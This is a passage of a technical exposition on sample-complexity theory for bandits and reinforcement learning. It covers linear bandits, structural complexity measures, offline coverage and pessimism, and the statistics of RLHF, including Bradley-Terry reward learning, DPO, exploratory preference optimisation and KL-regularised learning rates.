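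A better algorithm can't avoid this growth, because the lower bounds grow in the same way. But those bounds come from problems in which trying one option reveals almost nothing about the others. Agents do learn from text and images, so problems with these inputs must have structure that the worst case lacks. For example, an agent that tries one reply can usually learn something about similar replies from the result.

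### Learning about features

The simplest model of such similarity is the linear bandit. Each arm has d numerical features x, and its average reward is a weighted sum θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d with unknown weights θ. The agent learns the d weights instead of a separate average for every arm.

Suppose we describe each of the email assistant's drafts by two features, how detailed it is and how formal it is. The assistant has sent 1,000 drafts with features (1, 0), of which the user kept 50%, and 100 drafts with features (0, 1), of which the user kept 60%. Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, gives weights of about (0.5, 0.6). A draft with features (0.6, 0.8) then has an estimated approval rate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.78, although the assistant has never sent one.

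The margin of error is now a region around the estimated weights θ̂. Let V be the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all the arms pulled so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β²

which describes an ellipse for two features and an ellipsoid for more. If no feature list is longer than 1, a formula in *Residual Bootstrap Exploration for Stochastic Linear Bandit* (2022) gives

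β = R·√(d · ln((1+t)/δ)) + B

after t rounds, where R measures the noise and B limits the length of θ. For kept-or-discarded rewards R is 1/2, and with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 3.2. The ellipse extends 0.10 from its centre in the direction of detail, where the assistant has plenty of data, and 0.32 in the direction of formality. For any arm x, the margin is β·w(x), with w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x). It is 0.26 for the untried draft. An optimistic assistant therefore gives totals of 0.60 and 0.92 to the two familiar kinds of draft and 1.04 to the new one, and sends the new one.

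The confidence ellipsoid from textbook regression is valid only if the data points are fixed in advance, as *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) points out, but the assistant chooses each draft based on how earlier ones turned out. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) solve this problem by defining, for each direction in the space of weights, a bet that the errors will accumulate in that direction. The bet's expected value never rises, whatever arms the agent picks. They then average the bets over all directions and use Markov's inequality to show that the average has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. This bound gives a confidence ellipsoid that holds at every time step at once.

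The regret bound follows from summing the widths w. As with UCB, the regret in each round is at most twice the margin of the chosen arm, or 2βw. Each pull multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + w², so pulling an uncertain arm increases it a lot. But the determinant can't exceed (1 + T/d)^d after T rounds, which limits the sum of the w² to 2d·ln(1 + T/d). The widths therefore sum to at most √(2dT · ln(1 + T/d)). Since β is of order √(d·ln T), total regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

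The number of arms does not appear in this bound. With ten features and the other values as above, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss after about 30,000 messages, whether there are ten possible replies or 10⁴⁷⁰. The agent must still find the reply with the highest total, and searching 10⁴⁷⁰ candidates may be impossible even if learning about them is easy. The argument also relies on realizability, the assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. Here, that means some set of weights gives the exact approval rate of every reply.

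A similar approach works for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Steier gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, which is ten million for d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1. In the same survey, Steier warns against using such bounds with arbitrary neural network features, because the linearity assumption would probably be false.

### Three ways to measure structure

For problems that are not linear, theorists have looked for other quantities that can replace the number of states and actions in the bounds.

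The eluder dimension measures how long a class of functions can keep surprising a learner. It is the length of the longest list of inputs in which, for each input, two functions in the class agree on all the earlier inputs but disagree on that one. In the earlier examples for the "knows what it knows" learner, the eluder dimension is 5 for the weighted sum of five features (ignoring noise) and 1,023 for the 1,024 possible passwords. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) cites a proof that it can grow exponentially for neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold. Like a password, such a unit can give a positive output for a small patch of inputs and zero everywhere else. Bounds based on the eluder dimension can therefore be far too high for learnable problems.

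Bellman rank applies to MDPs and is defined by a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average error in the Bellman equation over the states that the policy visits. The Bellman rank is the number of rows needed to calculate all the others as weighted sums. For example, an assistant might see the full text of each email, while the text and everything that follows depend only on whether the user is rushed or relaxed. One policy leaves the user rushed 80% of the time and another 20%. If a candidate's errors under these policies are 0.38 and 0.02, its error must be 0.5 for a rushed user and −0.1 for a relaxed one. The assistant can then calculate that the candidate's error is 0.2 under a policy that leaves the user rushed half the time, without trying that policy. Two rows are enough to calculate all the others, so the rank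 is 2 however many different emails there are.

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced a more general quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient. It measures how much an agent has to lose per round in order to learn, at an exchange rate of c points per unit of information. Suppose the agent believes that A arms are equally good, but one of them may be better by Δ. If it picks arms at random, it loses at most Δ per round. It pulls the better arm in one round out of A, and the squared difference from what it expected is then Δ². The loss minus the value of the information is

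Δ − cΔ²/A

which is at most A/(4c), whatever Δ is. Regret over T rounds is about T times this coefficient plus c times the total estimation error E. The best choice of c gives √(ATE), the familiar √(AT) rate for bandits. In a linear bandit, d replaces A and the estimation error is itself of order d, which gives d√T again.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* describes a small decision-estimation coefficient as necessary and sufficient for learning from few samples. A small coefficient does not guarantee that a computer can find the right decisions in a reasonable time.

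### When linear values are not enough

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that, even with a simulator and an optimal value Q* that is linear in d known features, an agent can need a number of samples exponential in d or the horizon, whichever is smaller. The best action is the one with the highest Q*, but learning to act well from few samples can still require further assumptions, such as ones about the transitions.

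Their proof hides one good action among a very large number. With 4,001 features, one can construct about 37 trillion actions whose feature lists are all nearly perpendicular, so knowing the value of one action gives almost no information about the value of another. Suppose an episode has 50 steps. The secret action gives a large reward whenever the agent takes it, then ends the episode. Every other action gives nothing until the last step, where it gives a reward of 1 with a probability of at most one in 1.9 billion. That probability depends on how the chosen action's features overlap with those of the secret action. The resulting differences in value grow by a factor of at least 1.5 with each step back from the end, so they are large at the start while Q* remains exactly linear.

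The agent can guess among 37 trillion actions or try to measure the last-step rewards. With these numbers, the proof shows that the agent needs at least about 150 million samples on average to choose the right first action about 72% of the time.

The obvious algorithm fails because its errors grow as it works backward from the last step. It estimates the last step's values by least squares, uses them to estimate the values one step earlier, and so on. Weisz and colleagues show that each step can multiply the error by up to 2 + √(2d). With ten features (d) and ten steps (H), that can magnify an error 130 million times. Their bound for this method is of order H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/δ² samples for a policy within δ of optimal, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ in this example for δ = 1.

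Learning is sample-efficient again if the values of every policy, not only the best one, are linear in the features. The agent can then evaluate a policy by running it to the end of the episode, instead of building estimates on other estimates. The number of samples needed is polynomial even with trillions of actions, so the number of actions alone does not explain the lower bound. Linear rewards and transitions are also enough, as is a low Bellman rank. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, linear Q* is enough by itself, because one measurement gives the exact value.

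### Learning from a fixed dataset

Even with suitable features, an agent with a fixed dataset can't go and collect the examples it lacks. The usual measure of coverage compares how often the target policy and the data visit each state-action pair:

C = max over (s,a) of [ frequency under the target policy / frequency in the data ]

Suppose an old assistant drafted a reply to 99% of messages and summarised the other 1%. C is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, if the best policy is always to draft, and 1/0.01, or 100, if the best policy is always to summarise. In the second case, the log has to be about 100 times as long to contain the same number of relevant examples, and C is infinite if the log has no summaries.

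A pessimistic algorithm subtracts the margin of error from each estimate instead of adding it, and picks the action with the highest result. For example, suppose that in a log of 1,000 messages, the user kept 70% of 990 drafts and nine of ten summaries. An agent that compared only the averages would choose summaries, though their higher average may come from a few lucky results. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to both actions at once with 95% confidence, gives margins of 0.05 for drafts and 0.47 for summaries. Subtracting these leaves 0.65 for drafts and 0.43 for summaries, so the pessimistic agent chooses drafts.

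Optimism would be a mistake here, because an offline agent can't try an overrated action and find out before somebody deploys the policy.

To see why a pessimistic agent needs good data only on the best action a*, suppose that all the margins hold and that the agent chooses action b. Then

true value of b ≥ pessimistic total of b ≥ pessimistic total of a* ≥ true value of a* − 2 · margin of a*

The result does not include the margin of b or of any other bad action. If drafts really are best, the agent loses at most 0.09 per message, even though the log has almost no data on summaries. If summaries are best, the same formula gives a nearly useless bound, allowing a loss of up to 0.94. Pessimism prevents an agent from relying on lucky results, but it can't help the agent find a good action that the data barely cover.

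In an MDP, the agent applies the same subtraction at every step of planning, and the data must cover the states that a good policy visits as well as the actions it takes. For linear features, Steier gives the number of samples as a polynomial in d, C and H, divided by ε². A dataset of human comparisons must meet a similar coverage requirement.

### What the base model already covers

Developers of language models take a pretrained base model and train it further with rewards. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) treat the base model as the source of data and define its coverage with the same kind of ratio. For each response, they divide its probability under the optimal policy by its probability under the base model, and take the largest value. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model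 to get a good one. If a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio is about 10,000.

"Optimal" here means the best average reward after subtracting β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the base model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the coverage ratio can't exceed e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Foster and colleagues separately count the responses that somebody has to judge and the responses that the computer has to generate. If rewards are linear in d features, the number of judgements need not depend on coverage. But any algorithm that doesn't judge a large share of all possible responses must generate a number of responses at least of the order of the coverage ratio, up to the limit set by β. The proof uses a problem with one good response that the base model rarely produces. To find it, an algorithm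 can search through all the possible weights, which takes time exponential in d, or keep drawing from the base model until the response appears.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both costs under control in two phases:

1. Draw pairs of responses from the base model. Ask for rewards only if the width w of the difference in their features is above a threshold, as measured against the pairs already judged.
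2. Fit the weights by least squares and generate new responses that favour high estimated rewards, but ignore those estimates wherever the width is still above the threshold. Judge the new responses and refit.

The first phase may generate a huge number of pairs, but the determinant argument used for linear bandits bounds how many can be informative enough to judge.

Popular methods such as online DPO collect judgements on the current model's responses, so the number of judgements they need can also grow with the coverage ratio. Foster and colleagues also prove that changing the training objective can't fix this efficiently. Under a standard conjecture about hard logic problems, no algorithm that explores only by sampling from the kind of policy it trains can keep both the number of judgements and the running time polynomial. This result doesn't apply to SpannerSampling because it filters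 and rejects responses after generating them.

Long responses make coverage much worse. If the optimal policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose the right token at each of 100 steps, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A variant that explores from partial responses depends on the ratio per token, which is 2 in this example. But it requires the optimal policy to have a simple linear form at every token, which linear rewards do not guarantee.

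*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) interprets the lower bound as part of the evidence for a ceiling on current methods, which mostly make a model better at finding answers that were already within its reach. The bound is a minimum amount of computation, so it is a small obstacle when the ratio is 10,000 but a ceiling in practice when the ratio is 10³⁰, unless the algorithm can explore in smaller steps. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) goes further and proves that, in the worst case, any method that rewards only the outcome may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model. Foster and colleagues' lower count of judgements depends on linear rewards, which let a judgement of one response provide information about the others.

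### Losing coverage during training

A base model with good coverage is not enough if training destroys that coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) studies this problem for REINFORCE, the basic method behind most current training algorithms. REINFORCE repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that most increases average reward.

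Suppose the base model gives the best response one time in six. If we draw 26 responses, there is a 99% chance that the best response is among them, and we can keep it. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with coverage at least this good in which REINFORCE takes exponentially long. Average reward rises throughout, but at first the probability of the best response falls to about e^(−1/√ε), leaving out constants, where ε is the accuracy the developer wants. For ε = 0.0025, that is about one in 500 million. This can happen because training raises the average by moving probability from bad responses to mediocre ones, while the best response becomes rarer. The model then almost never produces the best response, so there is hardly any signal left to learn from. This happens even if the algorithm is given the exact direction of improvement, without sampling noise.

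A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy takes effect too late. Huang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty and a reference model that starts as the base model and is replaced by the current model after each period of training. Each period makes a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. For models that train only a final linear layer on fixed features, they prove that several algorithms of this kind, including versions of the widely used training methods PPO and GRPO, reach a nearly optimal policy, and that the total amount of training needed depends on the base model's coverage.

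### Do the bounds predict what happens?

Theorists long had little evidence that any bound predicted which problems would be hard for ordinary deep reinforcement learning. One candidate was the covering length, the number of steps that random play needs to have an even chance of trying every action in every state. Liu and Brunskill showed that it is polynomial if each move between two states has an equally likely move back, as in many grid worlds and, roughly, in the video game Pong. They suggested that this is why simple exploration succeeds in such games.

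In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested this and other bounds on 155 deterministic MDPs: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on Procgen levels and 33 on MiniGrid mazes. They listed every state of each MDP, up to tens of millions, to calculate the bounds exactly. They then ran PPO and DQN, two standard algorithms that explore mostly at random, for five million steps.

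In 104 of the 155 MDPs, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the best average result if all later actions were random. This was true of 80 of the 95 MDPs that PPO solved. Laidlaw and colleagues generalised the property with an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts, and commits to the first action of the best sequence. Over an episode of H steps with A actions, this takes H²·A^k·m steps in total. The effective horizon is k + log_A(m), for the best choice of k and the smallest m that works, and it expresses this total as a depth of exhaustive search.

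In the 20-page booking form, the agent is rewarded only if every click is correct. Random playouts almost never reach that reward, so the effective horizon is about 20. If every correct click earned a point, the effective horizon would be close to 1, apart from logarithmic terms. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. With three actions, this gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

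For the MDPs that an algorithm solved, the table shows how well each bound ranked them by the number of steps the algorithm needed. The last column gives the factor by which the bound was typically wrong.

| Bound | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error factor, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Optimistic exploration (SAH) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ |
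| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 10⁵ |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

The bound for optimistic exploration was typically closest in size but ranked the MDPs poorly, as expected for algorithms that don't explore optimistically. The planning window is an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps. The effective horizon ranked the MDPs about as well as one algorithm's results predicted the other's (a correlation of 0.77).

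The effective horizon was a weaker predictor of how much adding intermediate rewards to the mazes would help. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while the planning window reached 0.70 for DQN. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete list of states, so it is better suited to explaining difficulty after the fact than to predicting it for a new problem. The original analysis covered only deterministic environments and ignored generalisation between similar states. In a 2024 follow-up, Laidlaw, Banghua Zhu, Russell and Dragan addressed both gaps with SQIRL, an algorithm that collects data by acting at random and then applies a few rounds of value iteration using a neural network or another regression method. Its performance correlated strongly with that of PPO and DQN in a range of environments with random transitions.

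Language models start from a pretrained policy rather than a random one, so their ability to learn a task should depend on coverage, meaning how likely that policy already is to produce rewarded outputs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewarding models only for producing a target quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it about 3.5% of the time at first, made no progress for 40 training steps, and then learned. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. The much larger Qwen3-8B Base, which lacked coverage of the target, also failed, so size alone does not explain the results.

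The direction of the difference agrees with the theory, but coverage alone does not explain its size. At their starting rates, the larger model needs about 29 attempts per success and the smaller about 200, so simple repeated sampling would take about seven times as long for the smaller model but would still work. Its complete failure could be due to too few training steps or to a further loss of coverage during training.

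## Learning a reward from comparisons

Most of the bounds so far assume that the agent observes numerical rewards. In RLHF, people usually just pick the better of two answers, because comparing answers is easier than scoring them. Training a language model this way takes four steps:

1. Reference policy: fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
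2. Comparisons: for each prompt x, generate two answers and ask a person which is better.
3. Reward: fit a reward function r(x,y) to the recorded choices.
4. Policy: train the model to produce answers y with high estimated reward, with a penalty for moving away from π_ref.

The third step is a statistical estimation problem. Its errors matter more than usual because the fourth step favours the answers with the highest estimates, including those whose estimates are high only by mistake.

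### From choices to rewards

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Suppose the email assistant writes two drafts of a reply and the user picks one. If the drafts' rewards differ by 1, the user picks the better draft 73% of the time, and if they differ by 5, 99.3% of the time. The formula also sets the unit of reward, since each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of picking the better draft by e, or about 2.7. A large difference means that the user chooses consistently, but not necessarily that they care a lot. If someone always picks the draft without a typo, the learned reward for typos will be very negative, even if they hardly mind them.

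Maximum likelihood estimation picks the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. It maximises the sum of ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. With a single pair of drafts, the fitted win probability equals the observed win rate. If the user picked the first draft in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 0.99.

Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. If the rewards of all possible replies to one email rose by 10, every choice probability would stay the same. Chen and colleagues describe the reward as identifiable only up to a shift for each prompt. The shift doesn't change which reply is best, but the assistant can't learn from these comparisons whether even the best reply is worth sending, unless the user also compares replies with sending nothing.

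### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

The user's win rate for a draft is p, and after n comparisons the typical error in its estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). To convert this into an error in reward, one divides by the slope of the logistic function σ, which shows how much the win rate changes per unit of reward. The slope also happens to equal p(1−p), so the typical error in the reward difference is

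1/√(n · slope)

The table shows how many comparisons of the same two drafts reduce this error to 0.1.

| Reward difference | Better draft wins | Logistic slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 952 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 2,214 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

If the rewards of two drafts differ by 5, the better draft has a 51% chance of winning all of 100 comparisons. If it does, the maximum likelihood estimate of the difference is infinite unless the designer has set a limit. A few lopsided comparisons are enough to establish which draft is better, but establishing by how much takes a great many. The size of the difference matters when the agent uses it to predict the rewards of other drafts.

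### The error with many features

To learn about answers that nobody has compared, the agent needs features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, which in practice could come from a pretrained language model without its last layer. Let E be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated reward difference, averaged over the pairs in the data. Let γ be the smallest logistic slope for any reward difference that the designer considers possible. Leaving out constants, their argument has three steps:

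1. Curvature: if one moves the weights away from the truth, the average loss (the negative log-likelihood) changes by a linear term and a quadratic term. The curvature of the loss for each comparison is the logistic slope, so the quadratic term is at least γE².
2. Noise: the linear term comes from chance, meaning the gap between each actual choice and its probability. Chance contributes about 1/n to the squared noise in each of the d directions, so the linear term is at most E·√(d/n).
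3. Balance: the fitted weights have the lowest loss, so at those weights the quadratic increase can't be larger than the linear decrease. Hence γE² ≤ E·√(d/n).

Dividing by γE and adding a term for the failure probability δ gives

E ≤ C · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

for some constant C. The error shrinks like 1/√n and grows like √d. With ten features, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 34,000 comparisons if reward differences never exceed 1, and 29 million if they can reach 5. The second figure is too high partly because the proof allows for the same amount of noise in every comparison, although lopsided comparisons have less. In the single-pair calculation, the count grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

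Real reward models also adjust their features during training, so their rewards aren't linear in a fixed set of features. For that case, Zhu and colleagues could prove only a weaker bound, with a term that doesn't shrink with more comparisons.

People can also rank several answers at once. A ranking of four drafts contains six pairs, and OpenAI treated such pairs as separate comparisons when training InstructGPT, an early RLHF language model. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but using the probability of the whole ranking gives more precise estimates when there is a lot of data. Their bound for the separate-pairs method depends on the number of rankings, so the six pairs from one ranking don't count as six independent comparisons.

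### Fixed data and pessimism

The bound on E covers only pairs like those in the data. A policy that optimises the estimated reward may choose an answer unlike those in the data, and Zhu and colleagues give an example in which such a policy performs badly however large the dataset is.

Suppose the email assistant can write a draft with a joke, a greeting, both or neither. A joke changes the reward by −1 and a greeting by +0.1, so the best draft has a greeting and no joke. In 999 of 1,000 comparisons, both drafts contain a joke and only one has a greeting. The last comparison is between a draft with just a joke and one with neither. There is a 27% chance that the user picks the draft with the joke. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives jokes a positive weight, and the assistant puts one in every email, so each email scores at least 1 point less than the best draft. More comparisons of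 greetings don't help, so the average loss stays above 0.1 for any n.

A pessimistic estimate avoids this. The agent considers all the weights within the margin of error and scores each policy by the lowest average reward it gets under any of them. The margin for jokes, which is based on one comparison, is about 32 times as wide as the margin for greetings. The assistant therefore avoids jokes, and its loss shrinks like 1/√n. As with other logged data, the guarantee only requires the data to cover the best policy well. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, Zhu and colleagues measure each reward relative to a reference answer, and suggest using the most common kind in the data. They also prove that no method can improve on the rate √(d/n), for a given level of coverage and a limited reward range.

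Such margins are hard to calculate for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical substitute, because it keeps the model close to the kind of answers people have compared. They connect the failure of the plain estimate with a 2022 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that the true reward first rose and then fell as training on a learned reward continued.

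### One judgement for a whole episode

People often judge a finished piece of work rather than its individual steps. A user might compare two ways the assistant could handle a whole day's email. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, with each reward replaced by the total reward for the episode.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ask what an agent loses when a fixed dataset contains only one noisy score per episode. If the goal is the sum of the rewards, about H⁴C/ε² episodes are enough, where H is the number of steps and C measures how well the data cover each step. This is H times as many as when the data include a reward for every step. With H = 10, C = 2 and ε = 1, ignoring constants, that is 20,000 episodes instead of 2,000. A matching lower bound uses a problem with two actions and no randomness in the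 transitions, so the extra episodes are needed entirely because the data give a total instead of separate rewards.

Pairwise preferences between episodes give the same rate, up to constants that depend on the preference model. These constants can be very large for long episodes, because small differences at each step can add up until one episode is almost always preferred. If one ten-step episode earns 1 point more than another at every step, the total difference is 10, where the slope of the logistic function is 0.000045.

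However, Ren and Xie prove that any offline method may need on the order of 2^H episodes if an episode succeeds only when every step does, as with the 20-page booking form. A log of random clicks on that form contains the right button on each page about half the time, so it covers every step well. But only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and a failed attempt doesn't show which click was wrong. Ren and Xie define two coefficients that measure how much information about individual steps remains in the overall judgement and in planning. If both are moderate, the number of episodes needed is again polynomial.

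### The penalty for moving away

The penalty in the fourth step of RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

with the sum over all possible answers. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as π moves probability to answers that π_ref rarely gives. If π_ref chooses among ten drafts at random and π always sends the same one, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. Training maximises

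J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, always sending the same draft costs 0.23 points of reward.

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose π_ref picks each of two drafts half the time and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the best policy sends the better draft 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it does so 99.995% of the time.

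Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. Calculating Z would mean adding up terms for every possible answer, but Z is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels out, as does any constant added to all the rewards for one prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, substitutes this expression into the likelihood and adjusts the policy to fit the recorded choices, without a separate reward model.

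### Optimism with live comparisons

If people are available during training, the model can generate new answers for them to compare. Online DPO draws both answers from the current policy, so it tries something new only by chance. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even with two possible answers. If π_ref rarely gives the better answer and the penalty weight β is small, then with constant probability online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best value for the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

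A language model has too many possible answers for a separate UCB bonus on each. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), a method that Shicong Cen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies optimism to the reward function as a whole. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, it prefers the one under which the best policy would achieve the most. It does this by maximising

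log-likelihood of the choices + α · (best achievable value under r)

for a constant α. With a fixed dataset, it subtracts the second term instead, which makes the estimate pessimistic.

The unknown shift causes a difficulty here. A reward function could promise a higher value simply by adding 10 to every answer, without changing the likelihood at all. VPO therefore measures value relative to the average reward of a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. The formula for the best policy then simplifies the second term to

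−αβ · (average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y from π_cal)

so optimism amounts to making the answers of π_cal less likely. The probability has to go to other answers, and the recorded choices limit which ones.

Xie and colleagues propose a very similar method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO). It changes one line of online DPO, adding a term that lowers the probability of answers drawn from π_ref. In each round, people compare one answer from the current policy with one from π_ref. The analysis treats every token as a separate action, which works because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

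Both methods have root-T bounds. Chen and colleagues give the regret of VPO for d features as

exp(2R + R/β) · √(κdT)

up to logarithmic factors, where R limits the size of the rewards and κ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that π_cal and π_ref give to any answer. The rate √T is the same as for bandits with numerical rewards, but for R = 1 and β = 0.1 the exponential factor is 163,000. The bound for XPO avoids the exponential in 1/β. Up to smaller factors, after T rounds the best policy found is within

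e^(2R) · √( C · ln N / T )

of the optimum, where N is the number of policies under consideration. C is the coverage that the best possible set of data could provide, whatever π_ref does. With two possible answers C is at most 2, because data with equal numbers of each would cover any policy. XPO can therefore succeed in the example where online DPO gets stuck.

In a first experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. Its bound limits the number of comparisons but doesn't cover computing time. The optimistic term makes the training objective non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to become harder as β approaches zero. This fits the hardness result for new training objectives in the last section.

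### Large rewards

In the XPO bound, the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy grows as e^(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues described exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm can avoid this scaling by choosing better answers to compare against. Suppose an answer from π_ref has reward 0, the current policy's answer has reward 5 and the best answer has reward 6. Against the reference answer, the current answer wins 99.33% of the time and the best answer wins 99.75%. Each needs about 2,000 comparisons before the difference between these win rates is twice its typical error. Compared directly, the best answer beats the current one 73% of the time, and about 19 comparisons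 are enough.

The SE-POPO algorithm divides training into intervals. Within each interval, a fixed opponent policy supplies the second answer in every comparison. The optimistic term is the new policy's predicted win rate against this opponent, so it favors possible wins instead of possible reward. At the end of the interval, the new policy becomes the next opponent.

This works because of a lemma: as long as an answer is at most 1 point better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate, where R is now the range of possible rewards. This factor is 100 for R = 5 and grows only linearly with R. The lemma does not cover answers that are more than 1 point better, but in that case the policy has improved, and it can gain a full point only about R times. The number of comparisons is therefore polynomial in R. In experiments, SE-POPO also did better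 than methods with and without deliberate exploration on every benchmark in the study.

Gen Li and Yuling Yan found another solution in 2025, which Chen, Chi and colleagues describe as a refinement of VPO. Their method uses the current policy as the calibration policy and compares answers from two successive policies. For bandits, its regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with only polynomial dependence on everything else. For β = 1 this is T^(2/3), which grows faster than √T. But with R = 5 and β = 1, the exponential factor in the VPO bound is 3.3 million, so over a million rounds T^(2/3) is far smaller than the VPO bound.

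*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the bonus easier to estimate by calculating it from past comparisons, with the same formula for the margin of error as in linear bandits. The features are differences between the language model's internal representations of two answers. The theoretical margin still has to be divided by the smallest logistic slope, so in practice the paper sets the margin's scale from the data.

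### Why the penalty allows faster learning

A strong enough penalty makes learning much faster, although it is treated as a complication in the √T bounds. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. If two answers differ in reward by 0.1, an error of just over 0.1 in the estimated difference can make the agent choose the wrong one and lose 0.1. The worst-case loss is therefore about as large as the error in the reward, and both shrink like 1/√n.

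With the penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the reward. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective gives an exact expression for the loss of any other policy:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*)

When two distributions are close together, the KL divergence between them grows with the square of the difference. If the agent uses the formula with estimated rewards that are off by a small error e, which varies between answers, the loss is about

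(variance of e) / (2β)

In the two-draft example, with β = 1 and a true difference of 1, an estimate of 1.2 gives a loss of 0.0037. An estimate of 1.1, which has half the error, gives a loss of 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

Since the squared error in the reward shrinks like d/n, the loss shrinks like d/(βn). Reducing the loss to ε takes about d/(βε) comparisons instead of d/ε². In online learning, the loss in round t is about d/(βt). Summing 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T, so total regret is of order (d/β) ln T.

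Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues proved the first such fast rate in 2023, for learning without regard to reward along the way. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) extends it to comparisons when π_ref has good coverage. For rewards of limited size, it gives a method that samples in two stages and needs about

max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) · ln N

comparisons, where D measures the coverage of π_ref and N is the effective number of candidate reward functions. Poor coverage sets a minimum number of comparisons but doesn't multiply the cost of accuracy. With D = 10 and β = 0.1, the minimum is 10,000, ignoring the logarithm, and the second term is larger only for ε below 0.001. For small ε, a lower bound for learning from numerical rewards matches the second term.

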